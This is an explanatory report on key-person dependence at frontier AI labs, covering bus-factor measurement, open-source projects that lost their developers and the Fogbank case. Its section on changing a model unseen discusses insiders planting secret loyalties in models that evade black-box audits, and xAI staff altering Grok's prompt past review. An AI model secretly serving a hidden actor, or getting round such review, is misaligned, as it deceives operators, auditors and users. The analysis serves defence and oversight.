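# Key-person dependence and tacit knowledge in frontier AI teams

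## Key people, unwritten knowledge and access to AI training

A *key person* is someone whose loss would stop or badly slow an organisation's work, and *key-person dependence* is an organisation's reliance on one or a few such people. In a common case, the only engineer who understands a firm's billing system resigns, and for some months colleagues are afraid to change it. At companies that build frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day, this dependence affects safety as well as business. A few researchers may have unwritten knowledge about training these models that nobody else has. If their employer cannot replace them quickly, it may hesitate to limit their access or overrule them, and the controls meant to restrain them then depend partly on their consent.

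Software engineers measure dependence on key people with the *bus factor* (or truck factor), the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. Researchers estimate it from records of who wrote which files. *Replacement time* is how long an organisation needs before others can do a departed person's work. *Leverage* is the power to get one's way because refusing would hurt the other side more. A specialist who takes a long time to replace may still have no leverage if no rival would hire them.

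### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine what text it produces from the text it is given. A lab starts with random weights and runs training code that adjusts them over several stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, counts each identifiable step that substantively changes the model as a stage.

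In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment (a *token*) in text. The training code compares the model's guess with the real token and adjusts the weights so that the guess would have been slightly better, then repeats this across trillions of tokens. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a proprietary mix of internet text, public and private datasets and synthetic data for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

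Many developers now add a "midtraining" stage. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, describe the one they built at the chipmaker NVIDIA. It uses hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from real software-engineering material, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 in pretraining. The smaller of their two models solved 64.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, with midtraining and 60.7% without it.

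*Post-training* makes the model behave more as its developers want. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, each attempt receives a *reward signal* (a score from an automatic test, a person or another model), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers disagree about the order. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, puts fine-tuning first, as the foundation for reinforcement learning. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) team fine-tuned three of its six open models after reinforcement learning, on examples generated by other companies' models.

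In *deployment*, the lab puts the model into use. It writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and adds filters and monitoring.

*Privileged access* is permission to read or change things that most staff cannot, such as training data, training code or model weights. Its content changes from stage to stage:

| Stage | What a senior researcher may be able to alter | Who else can reach it |
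|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Choice of sources, data filters, training code and settings, saved copies of the weights | Anyone who publishes on the open web can reach the data, without knowing what the filters will keep |
| Post-training | Example answers, reward signals, training code, weights | Almost only insiders, because most of the data is private |
| Deployment | System prompt, filters, monitoring, the copy of the weights that serves users | Insiders; users can sometimes read the prompt |

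Outsiders generally cannot tell how many people at a given lab hold everything in the middle column. In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) raise concerns about two kinds of insider. Executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers and engineers work directly with the training pipeline, data and weights, and attract less attention than executives. A senior technical lead may well have both an executive's standing and an engineer's hands-on access.

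### Changing a model unseen

A reviewer can read the changed lines in ordinary software, but a model's behaviour comes from training, and its weights contain no line that a reviewer could identify as the problem. Someone who alters the training examples or the reward signal therefore leaves little trace in the finished model. If the same person also runs the filters that screen the data and the tests that vet the model, nobody else is well placed to detect the change.

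The extreme case is a *secret loyalty*, which *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines as a model advancing a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open models to have narrow secret loyalties. Black-box tests mostly missed them, while checks on the training data identified the planted examples. The check that worked best therefore depends on whoever vouches for the data, so it offers little protection if that person is the suspect.

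There are good reasons to doubt that one researcher acting alone could make a hidden and lasting change to an AI system's goals today. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ranks technical leads among the people best placed to try, because they have access, cover and a good chance of keeping their jobs after AI automates most research. But it describes the task as probably too hard for an individual without a lot of help from AI. Later training may erase the change, and a researcher who gets an AI system to do the work leaves written instructions that others can monitor. These obstacles offer much less protection against cruder changes.

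Two old precautions address the cruder kind. *Separation of duties* splits a sensitive task so that no one person can carry it out alone. *Second-person review* requires another competent person to approve a change before it takes effect. Two incidents at Elon Musk's company xAI show what can happen when such precautions are missing or bypassed. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction to the prompt of its chatbot Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had done so "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025). That May someone altered the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. This time xAI had a review process, but it "was circumvented", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg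 Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). VentureBeat reported that xAI promised to publish its prompts and add further checks.

Users caught the February change because they could read the prompt, and the May change was visible in Grok's replies. Outsiders cannot read a reward signal or a private dataset that way. As far as xAI has disclosed, neither episode involved a key person, so they are evidence only about access and review.

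An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, did not cover threats from insiders with access to systems that process model weights. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommended that, once AI can largely automate AI research, developers restrict everyone, including the chief executive and their "most privileged technical employees". Anthropic addresses this recommendation to the whole industry and does not promise to follow it alone.

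### Tacit, secret and senior

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Semantic Web and Creative AI*, 2025). *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies to machine learning a scheme by the sociologist Harry Collins that sorts tacit knowledge by how hard it is to acquire. Relational knowledge, the easiest to acquire, consists of details that authors leave out because they assume readers know the earlier work. Somatic knowledge, such as the ability to judge from a training log whether the code is correct, comes from experience. Collective knowledge consists of a community's shared habits, which no single member could fully state.

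The effect of losing a key person depends on the type of tacit knowledge involved. An engineer can write out relational knowledge in an afternoon if somebody asks. Somatic knowledge leaves with the person who has it, and a successor needs practice to rebuild it. Collective knowledge survives the loss of any one member, but may not survive the loss of half a team.

A secret differs from tacit knowledge in that its holder could write it down but withholds it. Singhal and colleagues complain that developers rarely explain in technical reports on frontier coding models how they construct, filter and weight the midtraining data. They then published their own blend, which is mainly code changes with the discussions around them (about 41%), whole code repositories (20%), repeated pretraining data (20%) and records of AI agents at work (10%). A developer that keeps such figures to itself has a secret.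 If an employee takes them to a rival, the developer loses its exclusivity but can still train its next model, which it may be unable to do if an employee leaves with tacit knowledge.

The border between them can shift. The same NVIDIA team found that quick tests on a base model did not reliably predict how good the model would be after post-training, so they had to run the fine-tuning each time to find out. Until somebody records a finding like that, only the people who wasted time on the tests know it. *Knowledge transfer* means getting what one person knows into documents, tools or other people, and AI may speed it up. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents language models as a way to draw unwritten know-how out of experts' behaviour and pass it on to novices. The system of Li and colleagues reimplemented 40 recent papers and came, on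 average, within about 10% of the results of the original code. But it was working from published methods and could learn from related published work, and little of either exists for a lab's largest training run.

A senior title gives someone authority over decisions, but it does not show how hard they would be to replace. A lab might fill a vice-president's post in weeks but struggle for a year to replace the engineer who keeps its training runs from crashing.

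### The argument in five steps

1. A few people hold some of the knowledge essential to training a frontier model, and nobody has written it down.
2. Replacing those people is slow.
3. They hold broad privileged access.
4. Restricting or dismissing them is therefore costly.
5. So they can refuse controls or shape them, and a reviewer who does not understand their work cannot check it.

The best-known estimate of how few people can build frontier models is rough and secondhand. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist recalls a technologist saying that "maybe 100 people" in the world could make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number had since grown. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, describes companies hiring from the same small pool and losing institutional knowledge each time someone leaves. It also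 reports that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

More people have access than have hard-to-replace knowledge. According to the LessWrong post, perhaps 500 to 2,000 insiders at frontier labs are worth watching. Most of them are presumably replaceable, and a lab loses little by restricting a replaceable person. The argument therefore applies only to people who have both the access and the knowledge, and a lab can stop it from applying by spreading the knowledge or narrowing the access.

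AI labs also have leverage over their key researchers. The Brookings commentary concedes that perhaps no employee can stop the release of a model alone, since executives control the budgets. Researchers who leave to found a company need enormous computing power, and Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) put the price of one frontier-sized training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers who join a rival lab don't have to pay for that computing power themselves.

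### What a restriction costs

The fourth step has a simple sum behind it. Let *p* be the chance that a restricted person leaves, *T* the replacement time in months and *V* the value the company loses in each month without them. The expected cost of the restriction is then

*p* × *T* × *V*

and a manager who thinks only of the company's interest imposes it only if its benefit is larger.

In an invented example, a lab wants to end one researcher's solo access to its post-training code. It estimates a 0.5 chance that she would resign, 6 months to replace her and a loss of $100 million a month until then. The expected cost is 0.5 × 6 × $100 million = $300 million. The restriction would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1.5 percentage points, an expected benefit of $150 million. Because the expected cost is higher, the manager leaves her access unchanged.

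If she had a trained deputy who could take over in a month, the cost would fall to 0.5 × 1 × $100 million = $50 million, and the manager would go ahead. Even dismissal, where *p* is 1, would cost $100 million instead of $600 million. The deputy alone changes the decision, since the researcher's ability and the size of the danger stay the same. The deputy could also review her changes, which answers the complaint in the fifth step that nobody else understands them. But she may foresee this, and if she enjoys her leverage, she has little reason to train someone who would end it.

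The sum is incomplete. Strictly, *p* should be the extra chance of departure that the restriction causes. Nobody knows that figure in advance, so a researcher can raise the manager's estimate just by hinting that she might leave. Colleagues may follow her, as most of OpenAI's staff threatened to do in November 2023 when its board dismissed the chief executive, and the lab then loses much more than one person's work. Much of the harm from a corrupted model would fall on outsiders, so a lab that counts only its own losses will set the benefit too low. The sum also assumes that *revocation*, taking away a person's access, works in practice. An administrator who alone holds the passwords can lose all formal authority and still control the system.

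### Cases for each step

Open-source software projects that lost their main developers are evidence on the first two steps, the concentration of knowledge and the time it takes to replace. So is Fogbank, a material for American nuclear warheads, whose makers had records to work from. What AI developers publish about their training runs helps show how much of the essential knowledge is written down. Barings Bank and San Francisco's city network did not involve AI, but in each case one person held broad access that others failed to check, so they test the third and fifth steps. The revolt at OpenAI tests the fourth and fifth. Noam Shazeer's two departures from Google give some idea of how much a single researcher's absence matters to a large company. xAI and Thinking Machines lost co-founders in quick succession, so they offer the most direct evidence on replacement time. Anthropic's rules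 for its founders and other insiders are evidence on access, and on whether a company can restrain the people it most depends on.

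## Open-source projects that lost their main developers: measuring the bus factor

Key-person dependence is easiest to study in open-source projects, because they publish their code along with a record of who changed which file and when. Anyone can use that record to estimate how many people a project could lose. In 1994 an employee of the US standards institute NIST posted a made-up death notice for Guido van Rossum, creator of the programming language Python, to Python's mailing list. The employee had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using Python was its dependence on van Rossum. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) recount the episode in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* and then try to quantify this kind of dependence.

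### From a change history to a number

Version-control software such as Git stores a project's history as a series of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, each with a developer's name on it. Avelino and colleagues first throw out documentation, images and code copied from other projects, and merge accounts that belong to the same person. Then they score every developer's *degree of authorship* (DOA) for every file the developer has touched:

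DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × *FA* + 0.164 × *DL* − 0.321 × ln(1 + *AC*)

*FA* is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. *DL* is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and *AC* is the number made by everyone else. Because of the logarithm, a colleague's hundredth change lowers the score much less than the first. Creating a file raises the score about as much as making seven later changes.

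A developer counts as an author of a file if their score for it is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file, so a file can have several authors. The program then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeats this until more than half the files have no author. The bus factor is the number of developers removed.

Take an invented project with six files and three developers, Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana created file 1 and has changed it 10 times since, and Ben has changed it 4 times:

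- Ana: 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 10 − 0.321 × ln 5 = 5.51
- Ben: 3.293 + 0.164 × 4 − 0.321 × ln 11 = 3.18

Ben is below 3.293, and has only 58% of Ana's score, so Ana is the sole author. She also created file 2, but has changed it only twice since, while Ben has changed it 12 times. Ben scores 4.91 and Ana 3.90, which is 79% of his score, so both are authors even though Ben made 12 of the 14 later changes. Suppose the same sums for the other four files give these results:

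| File | Authors | After Ana leaves | After Ben leaves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | nobody | nobody |
| 2 | Ana, Ben | Ben | nobody |
| 3 | Ana | nobody | nobody |
| 4 | Ana | nobody | nobody |
| 5 | Ben | Ben | nobody |
| 6 | Chloe | Chloe | Chloe |
| Files without an author | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The program removes Ana first because she is the author of four files. That leaves exactly half the files without an author, and the rule requires more than half, so the program also removes Ben and returns a bus factor of 2. Cury and Avelino (2024) present *Knowledge Islands*, a tool that calculates a bus factor for every folder of a project. Their pseudocode stops once half the files or fewer still have an author, which gives the same project a bus factor of 1.

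Removing the busiest author first is also only a shortcut. In *The CriticalSet problem*, Piccolo and Tagarelli (2026) prove that finding the most critical group of a given size is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large project. Because the person with the most files may share all of them with others, the shortcut may remove more people than necessary. Its errors therefore make a project look safer than it is. Piccolo and Tagarelli propose a score that gives a contributor one point for each file they support alone, half a point for each file shared with one other person, and so on. Ana gets 3.5 points, Ben 1.5 and Chloe 1, which shows the dependence on Ana better than a bus factor of 2 does.

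### What the number is worth

Avelino and colleagues ran their method on 133 popular GitHub projects. Of these, 45 (34%) had a bus factor of one and 42 (31%) had a bus factor of two. The Linux kernel had the highest, at 57.

They then asked the developers, who agreed at least partly in 84% of valid answers that the program had picked out the main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly that the project would be in trouble without those people, and most of those who disagreed said somebody else would take over. So the method is fairly good at finding who wrote the code, but much weaker at measuring how hard they would be to replace, which is what matters for leverage.

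A few projects had already lost their main developers. A GitHub employee had written 78% of the files in the app PocketHub, which was nearly inactive after GitHub stopped maintaining it. When the sole main author of dropwizard/metrics left, some problems went unresolved for a long time before another developer offered to take over. Homebrew-cask also lost its only main author, but a developer there reported no trouble, crediting thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers.

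Developers also complained that the formula gives too much credit to a file's creator and treats every file as equally important. The table compares the 2016 figures with those from two later studies. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, used a newer formula based on lines added, file size and days since the last change. Lisan and Norris (2024), in *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis*, used another algorithm on scientific software and asked the lead developers for their own estimates.

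| Project | Bus factor | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Homebrew | 250 or 2 | Whether Avelino and colleagues included thousands of small installation recipes |
| Rails | 9 or 455 | Formula, and about a decade of further work |
| Linux | 57 or 604 | Formula, and about a decade of further work; the lower figure leaves out driver code |
| PETSc | 28 to 32, or 7 | Algorithm against the lead developers' count of key people |

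A manager learns very little from reading that Rails has a bus factor of 455. Low numbers are more informative, since a project is unlikely to score one or two unless a few people wrote most of the code. Low numbers also seem to be associated with real risk, at least modestly. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) reports that projects with more core authors were less likely to go dormant, with a 20% lower hazard for each one-unit increase on a logarithmic scale.

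### Projects whose main developers all left

In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) calculated bus factors year by year for 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's latest one. In 315 projects (16%), everyone in the bus-factor group, usually one person, had left at some point.

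Of the 315 projects that lost their main developers, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person became a main developer. One was enough in 86% of these recoveries. The newcomer became a main developer within a year of the departure in 64% of them, and during the second year in 23%. The project composer/satis, for example, had lost both its main developers by December 2015 and had a successor by January 2017. The Point Cloud Library, with over 2,000 files, had lost all six of its main developers by mid-2015 and was much less active afterwards.

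In 52% of the surviving projects, all the new main developers had contributed before the old ones left. In 41% they were all newcomers, and the rest had some of each. Thirty-three of the new developers answered a survey. About half had stepped in because they used the software themselves, and only 16% mentioned wanting to save the project. Friendly and active owners helped them most. The most common obstacle was lack of time, followed by not being able to get permission to change the main repository, in some cases because the people who could grant it had disappeared.

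Having many contributors did not protect a project. When the main developers left, the median project that survived had 32 developers, and the median project that did not had 47. The surviving projects were also younger, at three years against four. Avelino and colleagues suggest that some of the older projects were finished or had failed to attract new developers.

The 41% recovery rate among open-source projects is not a good estimate of a company's chance of recovering. A company can appoint and pay a successor the next morning, and two of the survey's respondents dismissed the bus factor for that reason. But the open-source successors had the complete code and its history, and mostly knew the product as users. An AI lab's next pretraining lead might have the code and still not know why the last run worked. The finding that successors tend to be people already close to the project does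 seem to apply to AI labs, and it is an argument for training a deputy early.

These cases offer almost no evidence on leverage, because the main developers were mostly volunteers whom nobody was trying to restrict.

### What a change history misses

Researchers from the software company JetBrains and Bilkent University interviewed 12 engineers and surveyed 269 for *Bus Factor In Practice* (Jabrayilzade, Evtikhiev and colleagues, 2022). Of those surveyed, 63% had worked in the past year on a project they felt was at high risk of losing everyone who understood it.

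The survey asked how knowledge about a project arises and spreads. Commits came first and code reviews second, followed by discussions of reported problems, tests and documentation, with meetings and chat further down. The 2016 method uses only commits, so it may miss a senior engineer who reviews everybody's work but rarely writes code. It also doesn't account for forgetting, although 76% of respondents thought that knowledge of code fades, with a median guess that half is gone after four months. And it counts a project as in trouble only when half the files have lost their authors, while most respondents expected trouble before 20% had. With a 20% threshold, the method would count the invented project as in trouble if Ana alone left.

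Jabrayilzade and colleagues built a version of the bus factor calculation that gives credit for reviews and for meetings around the time of a change, and halves all credit about every five months. Across 13 JetBrains projects, its results differed from the engineers' own estimates by 5.46 people on average, slightly better than the 2016 method's 5.80. Both errors are large for a quantity that is often one or two. In seven of the eight projects where engineers had named the key people, the two methods produced the same list, mainly because review data was lacking. The lists contained only 39% of the people the engineers had named.

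The interviews give some idea of how hard it is to replace key developers. One team needed up to six person-months to get a project back on track, and others rewrote whole subsystems from scratch. Departed engineers often answered questions, but too abstractly to help someone stuck on a detail, as one would expect if much of their knowledge was tacit. One interviewee spent three years looking for a suitable hire. Another warned that publishing the list of key engineers could make the people on it feel irreplaceable and damage their relations with their employer.

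Who sets a project's direction is even harder to see in its change history. *Invisible Labor* (2025), an interview study of why long-term contributors leave, notes that a leader's departure can leave a project with unclear plans. The Linux kernel has one of the highest bus factors anyone has calculated, whichever formula they used, and could lose dozens of programmers and continue. But *Documentation* (Williams, 2026), a proposed addition to the kernel's own manual, explains that more than 100 maintainers look after their own parts, while one person, Linus Torvalds, normally merges everything into the official version. Others did this for one release in 2018, so the work can continue in his absence. Under the proposed plan, if nobody could do it any more, the organiser of the last maintainers' summit would have 72 hours to open a discussion, and the group would have two weeks to announce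 next steps. According to TechSpot, the project has since approved the plan, and Torvalds still has the final say on all contributions. Until this year, the project had no written procedure for losing him.

### Code written by AI

The bus factor calculation assumes that people understand the code they wrote, which was never quite true, and AI coding tools have made it much less true.

In 2025, Cury and Avelino tested how much code copied from ChatGPT could change bus factors. They collected GitHub files in which developers had linked to the ChatGPT conversations they copied code from, and found an average copying rate of 39%. For 24 well-known projects, they then selected between 10% and 50% of each developer's files and deducted 39% of the lines that developer had added to them. Of 120 recalculated bus factors, 87 (73%) changed, and all but one of those fell, typically by two people. The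 simulation assumes that developers gain no understanding from the lines they copy, so it shows how sensitive the bus factor is to copying but cannot show what developers know.

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that no discount for AI-written code can work, because the record looks the same whether the person who merged a module understands all of it or none of it. Wheeler predicts that AI-heavy systems with a high bus factor but little human understanding of the code will handle unfamiliar breakdowns badly, but concedes that nobody can test this until there is a way to measure understanding across a whole team.

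Having produced code with AI still seems to be some evidence that a developer understands it, though weaker evidence than having written it by hand. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment from November 2026 in which 35 people wrote one small program themselves and another with an AI chat assistant, then looked for errors the experimenter had planted in both and in a third program they had never seen. They found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the code they had made with AI and 66.9% in the unseen code. But these programs were tiny and only minutes old, and people who leave an agent to write whole modules probably understand much less of the code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers accepting code before anyone could explain it and then asking the AI to find the bugs.

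Tools that calculate the bus factor only partly account for AI agents. *Bus Factor Explorer* (Klimov, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that removes accounts GitHub labels as bots, but not commits that an agent makes under its user's name. Its most useful feature for managers is a simulation where they can untick a person's name to see which files would be at risk.

When developers leave, knowledge of the reasons behind the code may suffer more than the code itself. A practitioner quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) points out that a departing senior engineer leaves behind notes, messages and colleagues who remember, while the knowledge in an AI coding session is gone when the session ends. A team can partly fix this by saving its session transcripts, which could give it a better record of its reasons than most engineers ever wrote down, if people can find the relevant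 passages later.

### Measuring an AI training team

Labs keep their repositories private, so outsiders cannot calculate a frontier lab's bus factor. The calculation would fairly clearly cover the training code, the data filters, the scripts that launch jobs and the tests that score the model. If only one engineer had ever touched the code that feeds data to the chips, the calculation would show that, and the lab should want to know.

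This authorship measure would be much worse at finding the person who can diagnose a failing training run. Suppose the model's prediction error suddenly jumps some weeks into pretraining. Somebody has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy, slow the learning down or suspect the data, and a wrong guess wastes a lot of expensive computing time. The right fix may be to change one number in a settings file. Say the lead, who knows what to do, has made two such changes to a file that a colleague created and has changed 30 times. She scores 2.52 and he scores 8.96, so she does not count as an author of the file. If she works like this everywhere, she does not count as an author of anything, and the lab's bus factor is the same with or without her.

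Judgement about experiments is just as hard to see in a repository, which mostly shows the ideas that worked. Much of a senior researcher's value is in knowing which ideas failed and why. The code would have been the same if the NVIDIA researchers who learned that quick tests on a base model were misleading had never shared that finding. The assumption that authors understand their files is also especially weak for research code. O'Brien (2026), who studies how scientists program, writes in *Who is scientific code for?* that with AI agents, it is no longer true that at least one person understands why a piece of code exists. She finds scientists inventing private conventions for marking which parts humans should read, and these are also lost when their inventors leave.

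Sometimes the missing information is mundane. In *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025), a study of how companies manage open-source risk, an AI engineer describes a tool for labelling training data whose developer graduated and stopped maintaining it. Eventually, the only way to install it was to use a list of software versions that happened to be on the engineer's computer.

A high bus factor for code can hide a low one for decisions, and growth makes this worse. For example, a training team of 40 might have a code bus factor of 12, but only two members who can diagnose a failing run, and only one of those two might know how to choose the data mixture. If the team hires 20 more engineers who write a lot of code, its code bus factor might rise to 18 while the same two people still make the decisions. If those two leave, nearly every file will still have an author on the team,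 but the next big run may go badly.

A lab could apply the same procedure to decisions. It would list the decisions a training run needs, count the people who have shown they can make each one, and take the smallest count, since a run needs all of the decisions and not just half. For the imagined team, that number is 1. The evidence would have to come from what people can do. Wheeler suggests checking whether someone can predict how a system will behave or reconstruct the reason for an odd design choice. A lab could also give an engineer the log of an old failed run and ask what went wrong. Wheeler admits that people can pass such tests without real understanding, so the result would be a rough estimate, though of the right quantity.

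### Moving people between projects

When Avelino and colleagues asked developers in 2015 what softens the loss of a main developer, 36 answers mentioned documentation and 15 mentioned an active community. But documentation cannot help with what people are unable to write down. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (Monperrus, 2017) describes another remedy, moving people regularly from project to project so that nobody accumulates essential knowledge. The person who moves is slower for a while and often unhappy about it, and their old team slows down until it has learned what they knew. The organisation accepts many small delays to avoid a rare disaster. Monperrus also quotes a harsher rule, "If a programmer is indispensable, get rid of him as quickly as possible," from Gerald Weinberg's 1971 book on the psychology of programming.

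Some of the engineers interviewed at JetBrains and elsewhere also favoured rotation, along with talks by key developers and involving the whole team in decisions. Two preferred to keep key engineers through high salaries and good relations, which makes a departure less likely but doesn't reduce the team's dependence on them, and probably increases their leverage.

In an AI lab, rotation lets a successor learn by doing the work while their predecessor is still around to answer questions. But a beginner's mistake on a full-sized run is very expensive, and practice on small runs may not prepare anyone for what goes wrong on large ones. Rotation can also weaken security, because each person who takes a turn on the training code needs access to it. Unless the lab revokes the old access at each move, it will depend less on any one person but have more people who could tamper with a model.

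## Fogbank: a weapons material that could not be remade from records

In 2000, American weapons engineers needed to make more of a material called Fogbank for submarine warheads, but the old factory was gone, and so were nearly all the people who had run it. They had much less to work from than someone taking over an abandoned software project, who at least has all of its code. The engineers did make Fogbank again, about a year behind schedule, after discovering that the original had worked because of an impurity its makers had not known they needed.

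The government keeps Fogbank's composition and purpose secret. In 2007 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, told senators that it was an "interstage material". Experts concluded that it sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb, where the first explosion turns it into a very hot plasma that triggers the second. They also think it is an aerogel, a very light solid that is mostly gas. The defence news site TWZ gives these details in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

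### Eight years to restart production

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank for the W76 warhead, and the United States completed the last W76 in 1989. In the early 1990s the government ended production and dismantled the Fogbank factory, apart from a small pilot plant that made test quantities. It also stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, and began refurbishing old warheads instead of designing new ones. In 2000 NNSA started refurbishing the W76, which needed new Fogbank.

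NNSA saw the danger at once. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), NNSA listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks because it had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. NNSA planned to open a new factory by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. In the meantime it would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

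NNSA carried out none of this properly. The factory was the first that Y-12 had built in 30 years, and it opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules that the W76 manager had no authority to settle. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, then lost its funding to work on other weapons. When funding returned in 2004, the staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product, but they did less work than planned. NNSA had shelved the substitute at the start because computer models could not yet show that it would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy preferred a material that had been through real nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, it had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

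In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. NNSA declared a "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for all its laboratories and plants, but could not solve the problems in time. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

| Cost | Amount |
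|---|---|
| Fixing Fogbank production | $22 million |
| Developing the substitute after all | $23 million |
| Keeping the Pantex assembly plant and its technicians' skills on stand-by | $24 million |

Some sources give a higher figure of $92 million, but it includes the cost of the substitute twice. The $69 million was about 2% of the W76 programme's estimated cost of $3.1 billion.

Bad management explains much of the delay. GAO notes that the factory opened a year late and that the first refurbished warhead was late by almost exactly as much. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also thought that NNSA had managed Fogbank badly. But the agency needed those two years of practice only because it had lost the know-how, and two years was a good estimate. The factory opened in about March 2006 and NNSA was making usable Fogbank by the spring of 2008, so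 the replacement time was about two years once NNSA had a factory to practise in. Better management could have put those years before the deadline, but probably could not have avoided them.

### The missing impurity

Los Alamos, which designed the W76, published its own account in 2009, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*. According to TWZ's summary, engineers reconstructed the process from historical records and ran it in a factory that met modern safety requirements. The Fogbank they made did not work properly because it was purer than the original.

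Investigators traced the fault to one impurity. The old purification method had left some of it in, which subtly changed the material's structure in a way that a later manufacturing step relied on. The new method removed more of the impurity, so the later step went wrong. In the 1980s nobody had documented the impurity's role, tested for it or controlled the amount. The original makers had noted similar production failures, which would make sense if the amount had varied unnoticed. The new team then worked out the right concentration, and the factory has since added the impurity on purpose and measured it.

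The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s never knew why their process worked, so better minutes and retirement interviews with every one of them could have given NNSA only an accurate description of it. The original workers might have recognised the bad batches sooner than the newcomers did, but with the new purification method they would probably have made bad batches too. Stored samples of the old raw material and of each finished batch would have helped more, because a later chemist can test them for things nobody thought to measure at the time. An AI lab's training logs have the same limit as the minutes, because they contain only what somebody chose to record.

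In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA rejected GAO's statement that it had "lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material" and conceded only that retirements had complicated the work. NNSA was being criticized in the press and had reason to put it that way. Still, the two positions are closer than they look, because the records contained a recipe that could be followed but was incomplete.

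Employees' bargaining power depends on what their employer thinks it would lose if they left. A manager who saw the Fogbank crew make good material for years would have credited their skill, and the crew could have used that to bargain. But a rival that hired the whole crew and gave them modern equipment would probably have ended up with the pure, faulty version, because some of what made the crew look irreplaceable was in the factory and its supplies. The same may be true of a researcher whose training runs always succeed at one company, and neither she nor her employer can be sure until she works somewhere else.

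Written records can also mislead people when they are out of date. In a parallel programme for the B61 bomb, NNSA found that it could not reuse an old plastic part because the plastic failed under certain conditions. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better replacement but could not manufacture it. Those conditions came from requirements written in the 1960s, and the armed forces no longer used the bomb that way. For years nobody checked whether the reason for the requirement still held, and GAO found that the military took until March 2006 to change it. After that the old plastic was good enough, and NNSA took what it needed from bombs it was dismantling.

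### Copying a laser from journal articles

Fogbank is a single case, and much of it is secret. Harry Collins, whose scheme for sorting tacit knowledge was described earlier, had studied the same problem in a more open case. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which it had kept secret for two years. This carbon dioxide laser worked at atmospheric pressure, when others had reached only about half that. Other laboratories then tried to build their own, and for *The TEA Set* (1974) Collins interviewed the scientists to find out how they had learned to do it.

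The laser made a good test because it was cheap and simple. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. It was also obvious whether a copy worked, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

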